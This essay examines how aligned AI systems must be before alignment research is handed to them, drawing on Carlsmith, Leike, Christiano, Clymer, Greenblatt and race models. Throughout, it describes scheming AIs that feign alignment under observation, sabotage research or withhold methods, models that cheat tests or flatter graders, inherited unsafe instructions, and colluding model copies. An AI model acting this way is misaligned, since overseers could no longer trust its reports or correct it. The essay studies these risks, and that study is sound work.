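# How aligned must AI systems be before safety research can be handed to them?

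## What does it mean to hand safety research to AI systems, and where does the threshold come in?

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably tries to do what its developers intend, even when nobody can check. Today's alignment methods mostly depend on people understanding what the system is doing, and they will stop working once systems are much smarter than people. Some researchers think that, instead of finding new methods themselves, people may only need to build AI systems aligned enough to take over the remaining research. Those systems would then work out how to align their more powerful successors. This proposal implies a threshold of alignment that the systems must meet, whereas people usually discuss safety as a matter of degree.

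### What alignment research involves

Some alignment failures are mundane, such as when a system flatters the person who grades it or rigs a software test so that bad code passes. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Scheming is a more serious failure, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. A scheming system has every reason to behave well while people are watching. Jan Leike, who was head of alignment at OpenAI, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2023 that a system that wants to help and one that only pretends to will look exactly the same under observation.

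Alignment research is work to make AI systems aligned and to find out whether they are. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides it into experiments, conceptual work on what to aim for and how to measure it, and engineering to make a particular system more aligned.

*Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI did such a task. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, and public benchmarks that measure each kind. Claude had to find a way to train a model so that it misbehaved less but kept its other abilities. Claude took one failure at a time, searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained the model, and then repeated the process.

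This task could go wrong for different reasons. Claude might lack the skill to find a method that works. It might find one that teaches the model to do well on the benchmark but leaves it as deceptive as before, making the higher score misleading. If Claude were a schemer, it might know a good method and withhold it, or slip a flaw into the training data. People can guard against some of these failures because the task has a score and they can run further tests. Anthropic tested the best method in a separate audit, in which another program probed the model's behaviour over several turns of conversation, and the improvement persisted.

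Much alignment research has no clear measure of success. Someone has to decide what a benchmark should measure, for example, and Cotton-Barratt thinks this is often the hardest part of experimental work. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher now at Anthropic, points to questions that no experiment or proof can settle, such as whether an overall safety strategy is sound. People argue about such questions and form a view, but never learn the answer. Their record is weak, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. A task is hard to check when it has no clear criteria of success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. The AI's motives matter most on these tasks, because a checker who can't tell good work from bad has to rely on the AI.

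### Delegation and handoff

"Handing over" research can mean either delegation or handoff. Under delegation, AI systems do the research while humans still check it in ways that affect safety. Handoff is the point after which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and valid.

Carlsmith distinguishes between an "alignment MVP" and "hand-off" in the fifth essay of a series on how to solve the alignment problem. An alignment MVP is AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Hand-off is a separate milestone, at which humans have become obsolete as alignment researchers.

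An alignment MVP, an AI that does safety research safely and as well as the best humans, may still not be ready for handoff. Carlsmith argues that its safety may depend on humans, since it may do honest work partly because people supervise it and evaluate what it produces. In that case, the AI has been shown to be safe only with its supervisors, but handoff requires it to be safe without them. In principle, this gap could persist even for AI researchers well above human level. Supervisors wouldn't have to slow the work down, because they could let the research run, read it as it comes out and step in when they find a problem, as long as they find it in time.

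Delegating research to AI systems can become a handoff in practice if humans check too little of the work. Jan Leike told Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that he hoped to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. The work left to humans limits how much research can be done, so there is always a reason to reduce it. If humans must still do one hour of work in every hundred, a fixed human staff can support a hundred times as much research, and if they must do one hour in every thousand, a thousand times as much. Leike also wanted humans to stay in the loop permanently, but he granted that once AI systems do the work of millions of people, nobody could look at all of it and give detailed feedback, which means the humans in the loop may be reading only summaries.

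In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a codebase, and who would not notice if it planted a security hole, has handed off trust on a small scale. Accepting whatever file structure the AI suggests, unless it is obviously insane, hands off decisions. For the large-scale version, Kokotajlo imagines a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but studying the vizier is the better way to predict whether the kingdom will go to war. A human signature on a research plan is therefore poor evidence that humans are still keeping the research safe.

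A reader objected that these terms are slippery, since a company's employees could ruin it if they all chose to, yet nobody describes hiring them as a handoff of trust. The reader also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing off trust. Kokotajlo's post describes both kinds of handoff as "spectra rather than binaries", and *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, an organisation that studies the risks of misaligned AI, also allows for degrees. A developer could rely on AI systems completely for some tasks and keep humans on others, so there may well be no single date on which the handoff happens. The far end of the range still differs from the near end, because humans there have no working way to stop the AI systems if they turn out to have bad aims.

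### Where the idea came from

Carlsmith borrowed the term "alignment MVP" from Leike, who proposed in 2022 that the field aim to build one. In business, an MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that does something useful. Leike suggested that humans might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment, but could perhaps build a system aligned enough to speed up alignment research and let it help with the rest. The field had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and Leike thought it easier to recognise a good idea than to come up with one, so humans could sift what the AI produced. Carlsmith's later definition is stricter, because it requires the system to match the best human experts at every cognitive part of alignment research rather than just help with it.

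OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, announced a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within four years. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. Humans would have to align the first such researcher. The team planned to train it using other AI systems to help judge work that humans could not judge alone, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected the misalignment. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

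The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people and moved its members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The episode is some evidence about how far to rely on a company's promise of resources for safety, which any handoff plan needs. It is little evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher can work, since the team broke up long before it could have built one.

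Work on the idea continued after the team ended. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether language models can help to align themselves. OpenAI's current target is broader than alignment. The company said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents already complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

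### Enough ability, enough alignment, enough evidence

In January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike restated the goal as a model that is "as good as us at alignment research" and that its makers trust more than themselves to do this research well "because it's sufficiently aligned". This goal combines the model's ability, its level of alignment and its makers' trust. Each can have its own threshold, and a system can pass one while failing another.

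The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, a draft plan for a responsible AI company with a lead of up to a year over its rivals, calls the ability threshold Min-H, for minimum handoff capability. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* defines a system as reaching Min-H when its general abilities would suffice for a handoff if it were also sufficiently aligned. The system must at least be able to automate both AI development and the continuing technical work on safety, perhaps after some further training for those jobs. Because Min-H depends only on ability, a schemer can reach it, and a schemer that capable could do a great deal of damage.

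The alignment threshold is the minimum level of alignment at which one can expect a handover of safety research to go well. It depends on the work the AI system will do. People can rerun an experiment that a careless or slightly dishonest AI has reported on, but they are much less likely to catch a subtle bias in its advice on when to build the next, more powerful model. Redwood Research therefore requires that the AI systems not only avoid scheming but also be competent and really try to do the job, even on confusing, open-ended work where humans can't check the output effectively. Redwood Research also expects this kind of alignment to become harder to achieve as systems grow more capable past some point, because people find weaker systems easier to oversee. If so, a developer who waits for a more capable system may find it further from the alignment threshold.

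An alignment threshold is little use for making decisions if nobody can tell when a system has met it. Developers can't measure alignment directly, so they have to rely on tests and arguments, and the evidence threshold is the point at which these justify trusting the system. In the conversation with Wiblin, Leike distinguished methods that train a system to be more aligned from methods that show how aligned it is, and insisted on keeping them separate. If a developer trains a system on a test, passing that test is no longer evidence of alignment. A footnote in OpenAI's 2023 plan says that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved. A system might be aligned enough while the evidence remains weak, in which case a careful developer would hold back a system that would have done well. The more dangerous error is to trust a schemer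 that passes every test, which could end in catastrophe.

### Graded and binary safety

Safety is graded when every improvement lowers the risk somewhat. For example, a driver who slows from 60 to 50 kilometres an hour is less likely to kill someone, and slowing to 40 lowers the risk further, but no single speed separates dangerous driving from safe driving. Safety is binary when it depends on a condition that either holds or fails. If a lorry's load is 30 centimetres too high to pass under a bridge, lowering it by 10 centimetres still won't let the lorry through.

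Alignment comes in degrees, but handing over the research would succeed only if the system's alignment were above some threshold. The same improvement in alignment might then matter very little or make almost all the difference, depending on how aligned the system already was.

The existence of such a threshold is disputed, and anyone who believes in one has to define it. A system might only have to be as trustworthy as the human researchers it replaces, or it might have to make every later generation of AI better aligned than the last. Uncertainty about the threshold might make safety a matter of degree again in practice, because any improvement in alignment could be the one that reaches it. The threshold also affects when a company should hand over. Doing so too early leaves safety research to systems that are not fit to do it unchecked, but waiting uses up the company's lead time, which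 is how long it can delay before a rival catches up.

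## Why might a system that is only partly aligned be good enough?

### Two routes to an aligned superintelligence

The main argument for handing over research before alignment is solved compares two ways of reaching an aligned superintelligence. People could work out the entire solution themselves, which Carlsmith calls the humans-only path, or they could first build an alignment MVP, a safe expert-level AI researcher, and finish the work with its help. Carlsmith used to judge how hard alignment is by asking how hard the humans-only path is, but he now thinks that was the wrong question.

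He first argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. This is nearly true by definition, because an aligned superintelligence could do alignment research safely and well, and so would itself count as an alignment MVP. Weaker systems would plausibly qualify too. So if humans can build an aligned superintelligence without AI help, they can also build an alignment MVP.

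That holds for a real alignment MVP, but in practice a developer may not know whether its system is one. If it wrongly assumes so, it could receive sabotaged research, a risk that people working without AI do not run. Carlsmith suspects that much of the resistance to automated alignment research comes from this worry. He doubts that many people ever expected humans to do all the work. The classic picture of a "seed AI" that stays aligned as it repeatedly improves itself also involves automated alignment research. On his account, the critics think humans have to get further with alignment than the advocates plan to before AI takes over the research, so the two sides disagree mainly about how high the threshold is.

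Carlsmith also makes a more disputable claim, that an alignment MVP would be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. An AI at the level of top human experts would not necessarily be able to take over the world, so researchers could experiment on it and survive their mistakes. It would also be easier to supervise. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), overseeing systems less intelligent than humans "should not be that hard". But an alignment MVP is a borderline case, because it has to match the best human experts.

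Some people think the danger starts below that border, because any AI able to do serious science at the level of top humans would be a schemer by default. One version of this view, which the AI safety researcher Nate Soares broadly endorses, is that good research requires a mind to keep asking what it is trying to achieve and why. An AI that asks this about itself may conclude that it wants something its developers never intended. If that is right, most of the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence already arises with the alignment MVP, so building one first saves little work. Carlsmith replies that an AI can contribute to a field that has long-term goals without having such goals itself, for instance by doing limited tasks with near-term targets. He also expects that researchers can make progress on detecting and preventing scheming before they automate everything else.

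Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of plans to have AI solve alignment, objects that an AI doing alignment research needs to understand human psychology, game theory and computer security, whereas an AI looking for ways to make people more intelligent might need only biology. Carlsmith agrees that this counts against using AI for alignment research, but he considers the extra danger worth accepting because models trained on internet text learn these subjects anyway.

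The last step in the argument is that an alignment MVP would help with the remaining work. Building a helper first makes sense when the task is hard to do alone, the helper would make a large difference, and the helper is much easier to build than the task is to finish. Carlsmith gives folding the laundry as a case where it doesn't make sense. How much an alignment MVP would help depends on whether it is better than the best humans or only faster, though speed alone could matter a great deal. Redwood Research suggests that AI systems no more capable than top experts might run over 30 times as fast. At 30 times the speed, they would do two and a half years of a person's work in a month.

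Faster research would not help, however, if no amount of research at the level of top human experts could solve the problem, even with better AI researchers emerging along the way. Carlsmith treats this as a real possibility. Yudkowsky has pointed out that people argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano about alignment without settling it, even though both men were honest. If a thousand times as much research of the same quality would not settle such disagreements, decision-makers could still act on the wrong view. The field is young, so its disagreements so far are only weak evidence that more research would fail to settle them.

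In such a world, people could decide never to build superintelligence, or they could try to enhance human researchers. For example, they could emulate human brains in software, which might preserve human values without anyone having to instil them. Carlsmith points out that anyone who expects enhancement to work where an alignment MVP would fail has to explain why. Even without an alignment MVP, automated research could still produce evidence that the problem is this hard, which would strengthen the case for stopping.

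Advocates of handoff mostly expect each generation of AI systems to build a somewhat more capable one, so the first generation would not have to align a vastly smarter system directly. Whether partial alignment is good enough depends on how the remaining misalignment changes from one generation to the next.

### How misalignment could shrink from one generation to the next

An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its preferences. If developers got those preferences slightly wrong, the successors would inherit the error and might add more. In the 2017 post *Corrigibility*, Christiano argued that a corrigible agent would behave differently. He used "corrigible" broadly to describe an AI that helps people find out whether they built it correctly, fix its mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control.

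A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if it understands those preferences poorly. It only has to know that the overseer wants that understanding to improve. Suppose an AI wrongly believes that its developers care more about quick results than about hearing of failed experiments. If it is corrigible, it also knows that they would want to find and correct any such mistake, so it helps them do that, and its successor starts with a more accurate picture of what they want.

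Christiano called this a broad basin of attraction, meaning a wide range of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. Developers do not need to hit a precise target, because a system that starts close enough will move towards it. He compared the usual view of AI systems designing other AI systems to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall. He thought it could be more like walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead a straying walker back to the path.

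Christiano's argument applies only to agents that act on what the overseer wants now, including the overseer's wish to be able to correct them. Another agent might share the overseer's long-term values almost exactly but accept correction only as a means of promoting them. It would have a reason to resist as soon as it noticed a small difference between its values and the overseer's. An AI could therefore be inside the basin with quite inaccurate values, or outside it with nearly perfect ones, so a developer could not tell which by measuring only how closely its values matched human ones.

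The basin also gives alignment a threshold, even though alignment is a matter of degree. If two systems start inside the basin and one is slightly worse, they still end up in the same place because their successors remove the difference, whereas the successors of a system that starts outside preserve or enlarge its error. Christiano wrote that the basin allows people to treat failures as discrete events and to talk about whether an AI is benign as if that were a yes-or-no property. He admitted that the argument was informal and that some small changes to a mind would still take it out of the basin. He saw the task as designing agents that are unlikely to produce successors with those changes.

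An AI's willingness to accept correction may not be enough after a handoff, when humans are no longer correcting it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research therefore describes a "Basin of Good Deference". AI systems are in this basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems they build are more so, and to avoid catastrophe in the meantime. An AI that accepts correction but has poor judgement could fall outside the basin, for example if it wanted to keep its successors safe but increased their abilities faster than it learned to align them. Humans could make up for some weaknesses at first, perhaps by making the strategic decisions themselves until a later generation of AI could take over.

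The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer sets out the reasoning as an induction, a proof that establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. He starts with AI agents that behave as safely as the human researchers they replace. Behaving safely includes trying to stay safe, so these agents question one another, test each other for hidden misalignment and make the tests harder as their work becomes more complex. Clymer also requires that the agents not all go wrong in the same circumstances. He argues that under these conditions they will initially preserve their own safety as well as they would if humans had stayed involved, and that if they do so at one step, they will do so at the next, until the work is finished.

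Clymer illustrates this with a ball in a bowl. Each increase in capability nudges the ball away from the centre. If the nudge is small, the agents find and repair what broke and the ball rolls back, but a hard enough nudge sends it over the rim. He therefore wants each generation to align a successor that is only slightly more capable, with enough time between steps to make repairs.

Clymer's induction supports only a relative conclusion, that replacing humans with AI agents makes things no worse. If alignment would decay even with humans involved, the induction would still hold and the handoff would still end badly. The process would be safe in absolute terms if AI systems behaved like the bowl, but Clymer says he does not know whether real ones do.

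### An illustration with numbers

A toy example can show how a threshold arises and what moves it. The numbers are purely illustrative and describe no real system. Let *m* be a system's misalignment, from 0 for none to 1 for total. Each generation builds the next, and misalignment changes as follows, stopping if it reaches 1:

*m*(next) = *m* + *d* − *k* · *m* · (1 − *m*)

Here *d* is the new misalignment that each generation introduces, for instance because it is more capable than the last and encounters unfamiliar situations. The last term is the correction, and *k* is its strength. The correction is small when *m* is near 0, because there is little to correct, and when *m* is near 1, because hardly any of the system still works to correct misalignment.

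Misalignment stays the same when the correction cancels *d*. With *k* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.04, this happens at *m* = 0.2, the bottom of the bowl, and at *m* = 0.8, the rim. If a system starts below 0.8, its descendants settle at 0.2, but if it starts above 0.8, their misalignment rises to 1.

Two nearly identical starting points show the effect. Misalignment that starts at 0.79 falls to 0.76 after ten generations, 0.67 after twenty and 0.22 after fifty. If it starts at 0.81, it rises to 0.84 after ten generations and reaches 1 at the twentieth. Someone comparing the two systems would see almost no difference at the start and little after several generations. A system that starts at 0.5 ends at the same level as one that starts at 0.79, but reaches it sooner.

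The threshold moves when *d* changes. This table keeps *k* at 0.25:

| New misalignment per generation (*d*) | Level at which good starts settle | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.07 | none | none |

The correction is strongest at *m* = 0.5, where it equals *k*/4, or 0.0625. If *d* is larger than that, misalignment grows at every level, so no starting level of alignment is good enough. With *d* = 0.07, even a perfectly aligned system has totally misaligned descendants after 58 generations. The decline is easy to miss because misalignment rises by less than 0.01 per generation when *m* is near 0.5.

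So the same system could be good enough for a cautious developer but not for a hasty one. Suppose that a large jump in capability brings *d* = 0.08, which is so much that no starting level of alignment is high enough. If a developer splits it into two jumps of 0.04, with a full round of correction after each, the threshold becomes 0.8. This only works if smaller jumps bring less new misalignment. If every training run adds the same amount however small the jump, splitting the jump adds more misalignment in total. Smaller steps also take longer, which uses up lead time.

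The threshold exists in this example because the system corrects itself. Suppose instead that people outside the system correct it, and do so equally well however misaligned it is. The correction is then *k* · *m*, and with *d* = 0.04 misalignment settles at 0.16 wherever it starts. There is no threshold, and any improvement in *k* or *d* lowers the final level smoothly. This suggests that safety can remain a matter of degree under delegation as long as human checks work, and that it becomes all-or-nothing when the correction is also handed to the system. Human checks would weaken, though, as the systems became harder to understand. Other models represent the race between safety and capability in more detail and may not share this one's assumptions.

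### Can errors build up faster than AI systems correct them?

Whether real AI systems would correct themselves strongly enough is an empirical question. Suppose that alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each new generation and can't be restored once lost. Its chance of surviving fifty generations is then about 36%. Self-correction solves this problem only if the risk falls over successive generations. If the risk started at 2% and halved with each generation, the total would stay below 4% over any number of generations. Advocates of the basin expect such a decline, because each generation should be better than the last at aligning its successor. Small errors that the systems can repair also matter less than the rare large one, such as a scheming successor that would not try to repair anything.

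Experiments so far give clearer evidence that errors persist and grow than that systems correct them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Roesner and Kohno of an AI system that rewrites its own instructions. Some practice tasks involved websites with untrustworthy security certificates, so the system added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks. They still did so after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks, which apparently gave the system no reason to remove the instruction.

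A model can also lose an initial advantage in alignment. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), Han, Xiong and colleagues trained a small language model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. They then gave it easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool, and kept a record of its rewards in its prompt. At first, the trained model used the tool on 57% of hard problems, compared with 45% for the same model without this training. After five rounds, the trained model had fallen behind, at 17% compared with 25%. Tool use is a very weak proxy for alignment, and nothing in the experiment pushed the model back towards good behaviour, so in the terms of the toy example, Han and colleagues measured *d* with *k* set to zero.

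Developers can try to build correction into the process that produces each successor. Pu and colleagues describe a method called ReSI, which produces several candidate successors and keeps the one with the largest safety gain, provided that it remains helpful and follows instructions. Four models went through one to three rounds. This is some evidence that selection can push towards safety, but we can infer little from three rounds about what would happen over dozens. It is also a much easier case than a system that changes the selection process itself. There are mathematical results on whether agents preserve their goals when they modify themselves, but they apply to idealised agents under special assumptions. Pu and colleagues consider it an open question whether alignment lasts when systems built on language models revise and reuse their own methods of improvement many times.

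### What if every copy makes the same mistake?

AI agents are much less useful as checks on one another if they are all copies of one model. Clymer imagines a piece of philosophy that spreads through the whole population and changes its values. Humans might notice and object, but an agent persuaded by the same idea would see nothing to report. In the toy example, this would weaken the correction when the system most needed it. Greenblatt has a similar concern about hijacks (inputs that turn an AI against its developers) if one affected agent could pass them on to others.

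Han and colleagues produced a simple version of this with eight copies of another small model. In each round, every copy chose whether to collude with the others. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough copies colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while the other copies' capital stayed the same. In the version where four colluders were enough, one kind of alignment training cut the collusion rate from 77% to 36%, but the rate then rose over the three rounds as the copies saw that collusion was profitable. In versions that required six or all eight to collude, the copies colluded less after early failures. The researchers built a tipping point into the payoffs, so the experiment cannot show that one exists in real research teams. It does show that bad behaviour can spread among copies that see each other's results, and that training which looks effective at first may not stop it.

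Clymer responds by requiring variety among AI agents. Developers could train them on different data and in different ways, so that an idea that corrupts some of them leaves others able to raise the alarm. He requires that the agents' failures be no more correlated with one another than with human failures, which is a demanding standard for models that share most of their training data. A company would also have to pay to train and maintain several systems when one might do the work, and it would need good evidence that the systems differed in the ways that mattered.

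### Is it like hiring for a job you don't know how to do?

Another objection is that people who cannot do the research are poorly qualified to choose who should do it. As Clymer describes the objection, handing over the research is like "hiring for a job you don't know how to do". Having AI systems choose their successors would then be like hiring a recruiter to hire another recruiter, who eventually hires the manager.

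He thinks the comparison is misleading because a manager normally has skills and knowledge that a new employee lacks. AI systems doing the research would have all the skills of the people they replaced and know everything those people knew about the project. Developers would also work with the systems for months before handing over. If the systems were repeatedly right when the humans disagreed with them, the humans would have good reason to trust the systems' judgement over their own.

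This answers doubts about competence well, at least on questions where people eventually learn who was right. It does less to settle doubts about motives, since a schemer would build up the same record of good advice as an honest AI. Clymer accepts that the trust condition will be harder to verify than the capability condition, and much of the case for handing over depends on ruling out such pretence in the first system. If the first system is wrongly judged honest, a chain of successors cannot correct the mistake, because a schemer would have no reason to choose an honest successor.

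### What if the flaws are invisible until it is too late?

Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that even an honest and willing AI may be unable to correct itself. He compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake, but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders quickly find and fix leaks and poor handling. Further tests on the lake reveal no more problems, but the ship may still break up in a storm. To make it safe, the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake and how those differences affect each part of the ship.

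For AI, the storm comes after a system has run many large research projects, redesigned itself and thought hard about its own motives. Gillen gives examples of flaws that might appear only then. An AI might behave well out of habits that it abandons once it examines them. It might defer to its overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more, which would happen less and less often. A corrigible AI would report such a flaw if it saw one, but until conditions change it is guessing which flaws will appear, just as its developers are. Training against the flaws that do appear may also teach the AI to pass the tests without removing the cause. Gillen concludes that this way of building advanced AI is almost certain to fail.

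A reader asked Gillen why an AI couldn't start to notice a problem under the new conditions and report it while it still wants to. Gillen conceded that it could, for instance if its sense of how much its overseer knows changed gradually, leaving time to raise the alarm. He thought most of his examples were more abrupt, because a mind that notices it does not endorse a habit tends to drop it quickly. The reader answered that people often take years to change their habits, and that many who lose their religious faith do so in stages. These comparisons show that gradual change is possible, but they are poor evidence about how fast an AI that could rewrite itself would change.

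Small steps are the main defence here too. If each generation faces conditions only slightly different from those of the last, no generation has to predict behaviour in conditions far from those already tested. But motives may not change smoothly even if ability does, and a flaw might stay hidden through many small steps and then appear suddenly. Greenblatt's strategy assumes that ordinary changes in conditions are unlikely to make careful tests badly misleading, provided developers have separately dealt with scheming, tampering and similar problems. Gillen expects the worst failures to come from those ordinary changes. He is confident because he has thought through many ways a hypothetical AI could pass every test and fail later, though he acknowledges that people who look for such flaws may overestimate how likely they are.

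### Does the basin exist?

Greenblatt is unsure how the Basin of Good Deference would work, how easily AI systems could get into it, or whether it is real, although he feels fairly confident that something like it is. Getting in may not be enough, because the systems must also improve fast enough to deal with outside risks such as a reckless rival. He calls the extra effort needed to stay in the basin, relative to the effort spent on capabilities, the "deference-goodness tax". That extra effort could be negligible or ten times the effort spent on capabilities. If it is that large, systems that would eventually have corrected themselves might not have enough time to do so. How good the first systems must be therefore depends partly on how much time they will have.

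Greenblatt guesses that AI systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead time, such as a month. He marks this estimate with a question mark, and it leaves out the chance of failing to achieve a good start. If there is no basin, he thinks people could hand over other tasks but not the work of making later handovers go well. They would eventually need a different way out, such as a pause of several decades in which humans did the alignment research. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach.

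## Do models of the race between safety and capability contain a threshold?

Several researchers have built mathematical models of a race in which AI developers trade safety for speed. Some of these models treat safety as a matter of degree, while others contain a threshold. A model that assumes a threshold can show how people would behave if one existed, but it is no evidence that one does. A model in which the threshold follows from other assumptions is better evidence, as long as those assumptions are sound.

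### A race where every bit of safety counts

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety.

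A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* · *e* to it. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n* if there are *n* teams, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

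*s* = *μ* / (*e* · *n*)

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams become a little friendlier, so that *e* = 0.8, they choose 0.625 and the chance of disaster falls to 37.5%.

If the two teams with *e* = 1 learn their capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information in risky technology races*, attribute this result to the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. When they added luck to the model, openness about capabilities was more dangerous than secrecy only if a small lead almost guaranteed victory.

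Safety in this model is graded, because raising *s* by 0.01 always lowers the winner's risk by one percentage point. Economists who model the AI race often make a similar assumption. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), for instance, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and more safety means less risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models the race over time. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge *S*, which multiplies the monthly risk of catastrophe by e^(−*S*). With Gan's illustrative numbers, a year of research cuts the risk at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, and a second year cuts it to 36% of that. The risk falls smoothly as knowledge grows and never reaches zero, so the model has no threshold at which knowledge becomes sufficient. When three companies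 race, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on their research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%.

Even this model has an implicit threshold. Gan stops counting risk once AI surpasses human scientists in every field, assuming that the danger is then over, for example because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. In effect, Gan treats risk as a matter of degree until the handoff and assumes that the handoff works.

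### What changes if there is a pass mark

A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows what a threshold would do. Suppose the two teams again have *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 and don't know their capabilities, but both know that *s* = 0.5 is a pass mark. An AI at or above the mark is safe, and any AI below it has the same chance of disaster, *d*, whether *s* is 0.49 or 0.

A team now has no reason to go beyond the threshold, because extra precautions slow it down without adding safety. It also has no reason to stop a little short, because it would be slowed down by precautions that don't work. Its only sensible choices are therefore exactly 0.5 and 0.

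If both teams aim at the mark, each wins half the time and there is no disaster, so each gets 0.5 on average. A team that drops its precautions instead gets a head start of 0.5, which raises its chance of winning to 7/8, but its AI then works only with probability 1 − *d*. The team does better by dropping its precautions if 7/8 · (1 − *d*) is more than 1/2, so *d* must be below about 43%.

Once both teams have dropped safety, going back is harder. Each gets 1/2 · (1 − *d*), while a team that returned to the mark alone would win only one race in eight, so it would return only if *d* were above 75%. Above that level, both teams do exactly enough safety work to meet the mark, and when *d* is below 43%, neither does any. Between 43% and 75%, either outcome is stable, and the result depends on what each team expects the other to do.

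A precaution level of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster on the slope and no chance with the step. On the slope, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.8 cuts the chance of disaster by 12.5 percentage points. With the step, the same reduction doesn't lower the chance of disaster for teams that already meet the threshold, but it makes them less tempted to go below it, since dropping safety now benefits a team only if *d* is below about 34%.

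### Two finish lines

The alignment researcher Leo Gao describes a race between two fields of research rather than between teams. Capability research finishes when someone can build an AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Alignment research finishes when people know how to align that AI. If capability research finishes first, people have lost. Finishing alignment research first is necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient, because people could still fail later if alignment doesn't keep up with further gains in capability.

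The threshold here applies to the whole field's knowledge, whereas a handoff needs a threshold for a particular system. Gao's main worry, however, is about automation. He thinks AI systems may do most AI research before any of them is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. If automation then speeds up safety and capability research equally, whichever is ahead will stay ahead, and he suspects that will be capability research.

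Suppose capability research needs eight more years to reach its goal and alignment research needs fifteen. If AI makes both ten times as fast, they need about ten months and eighteen months. The gap shrinks from seven years to about eight months, but capability research still finishes first. For alignment research to finish first, automation would have to speed it up almost twice as much as it speeds up capability research. Equal acceleration preserves the order in which the fields would have finished anyway, so a field that has more work left when automation begins could still finish first if it is moving faster. Gao's worry therefore applies if capability research has less work left and is moving at least as fast.

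One objection Gao considers is that AI might help alignment research more than capability research, because capability research has mostly relied on adding hardware while alignment depends more on ideas. He replies that companies may rely on hardware only because custom engineering is expensive, and that AI could make it cheap. He adds that as long as AI works by making human researchers more productive, capability research gains more because it employs more people.

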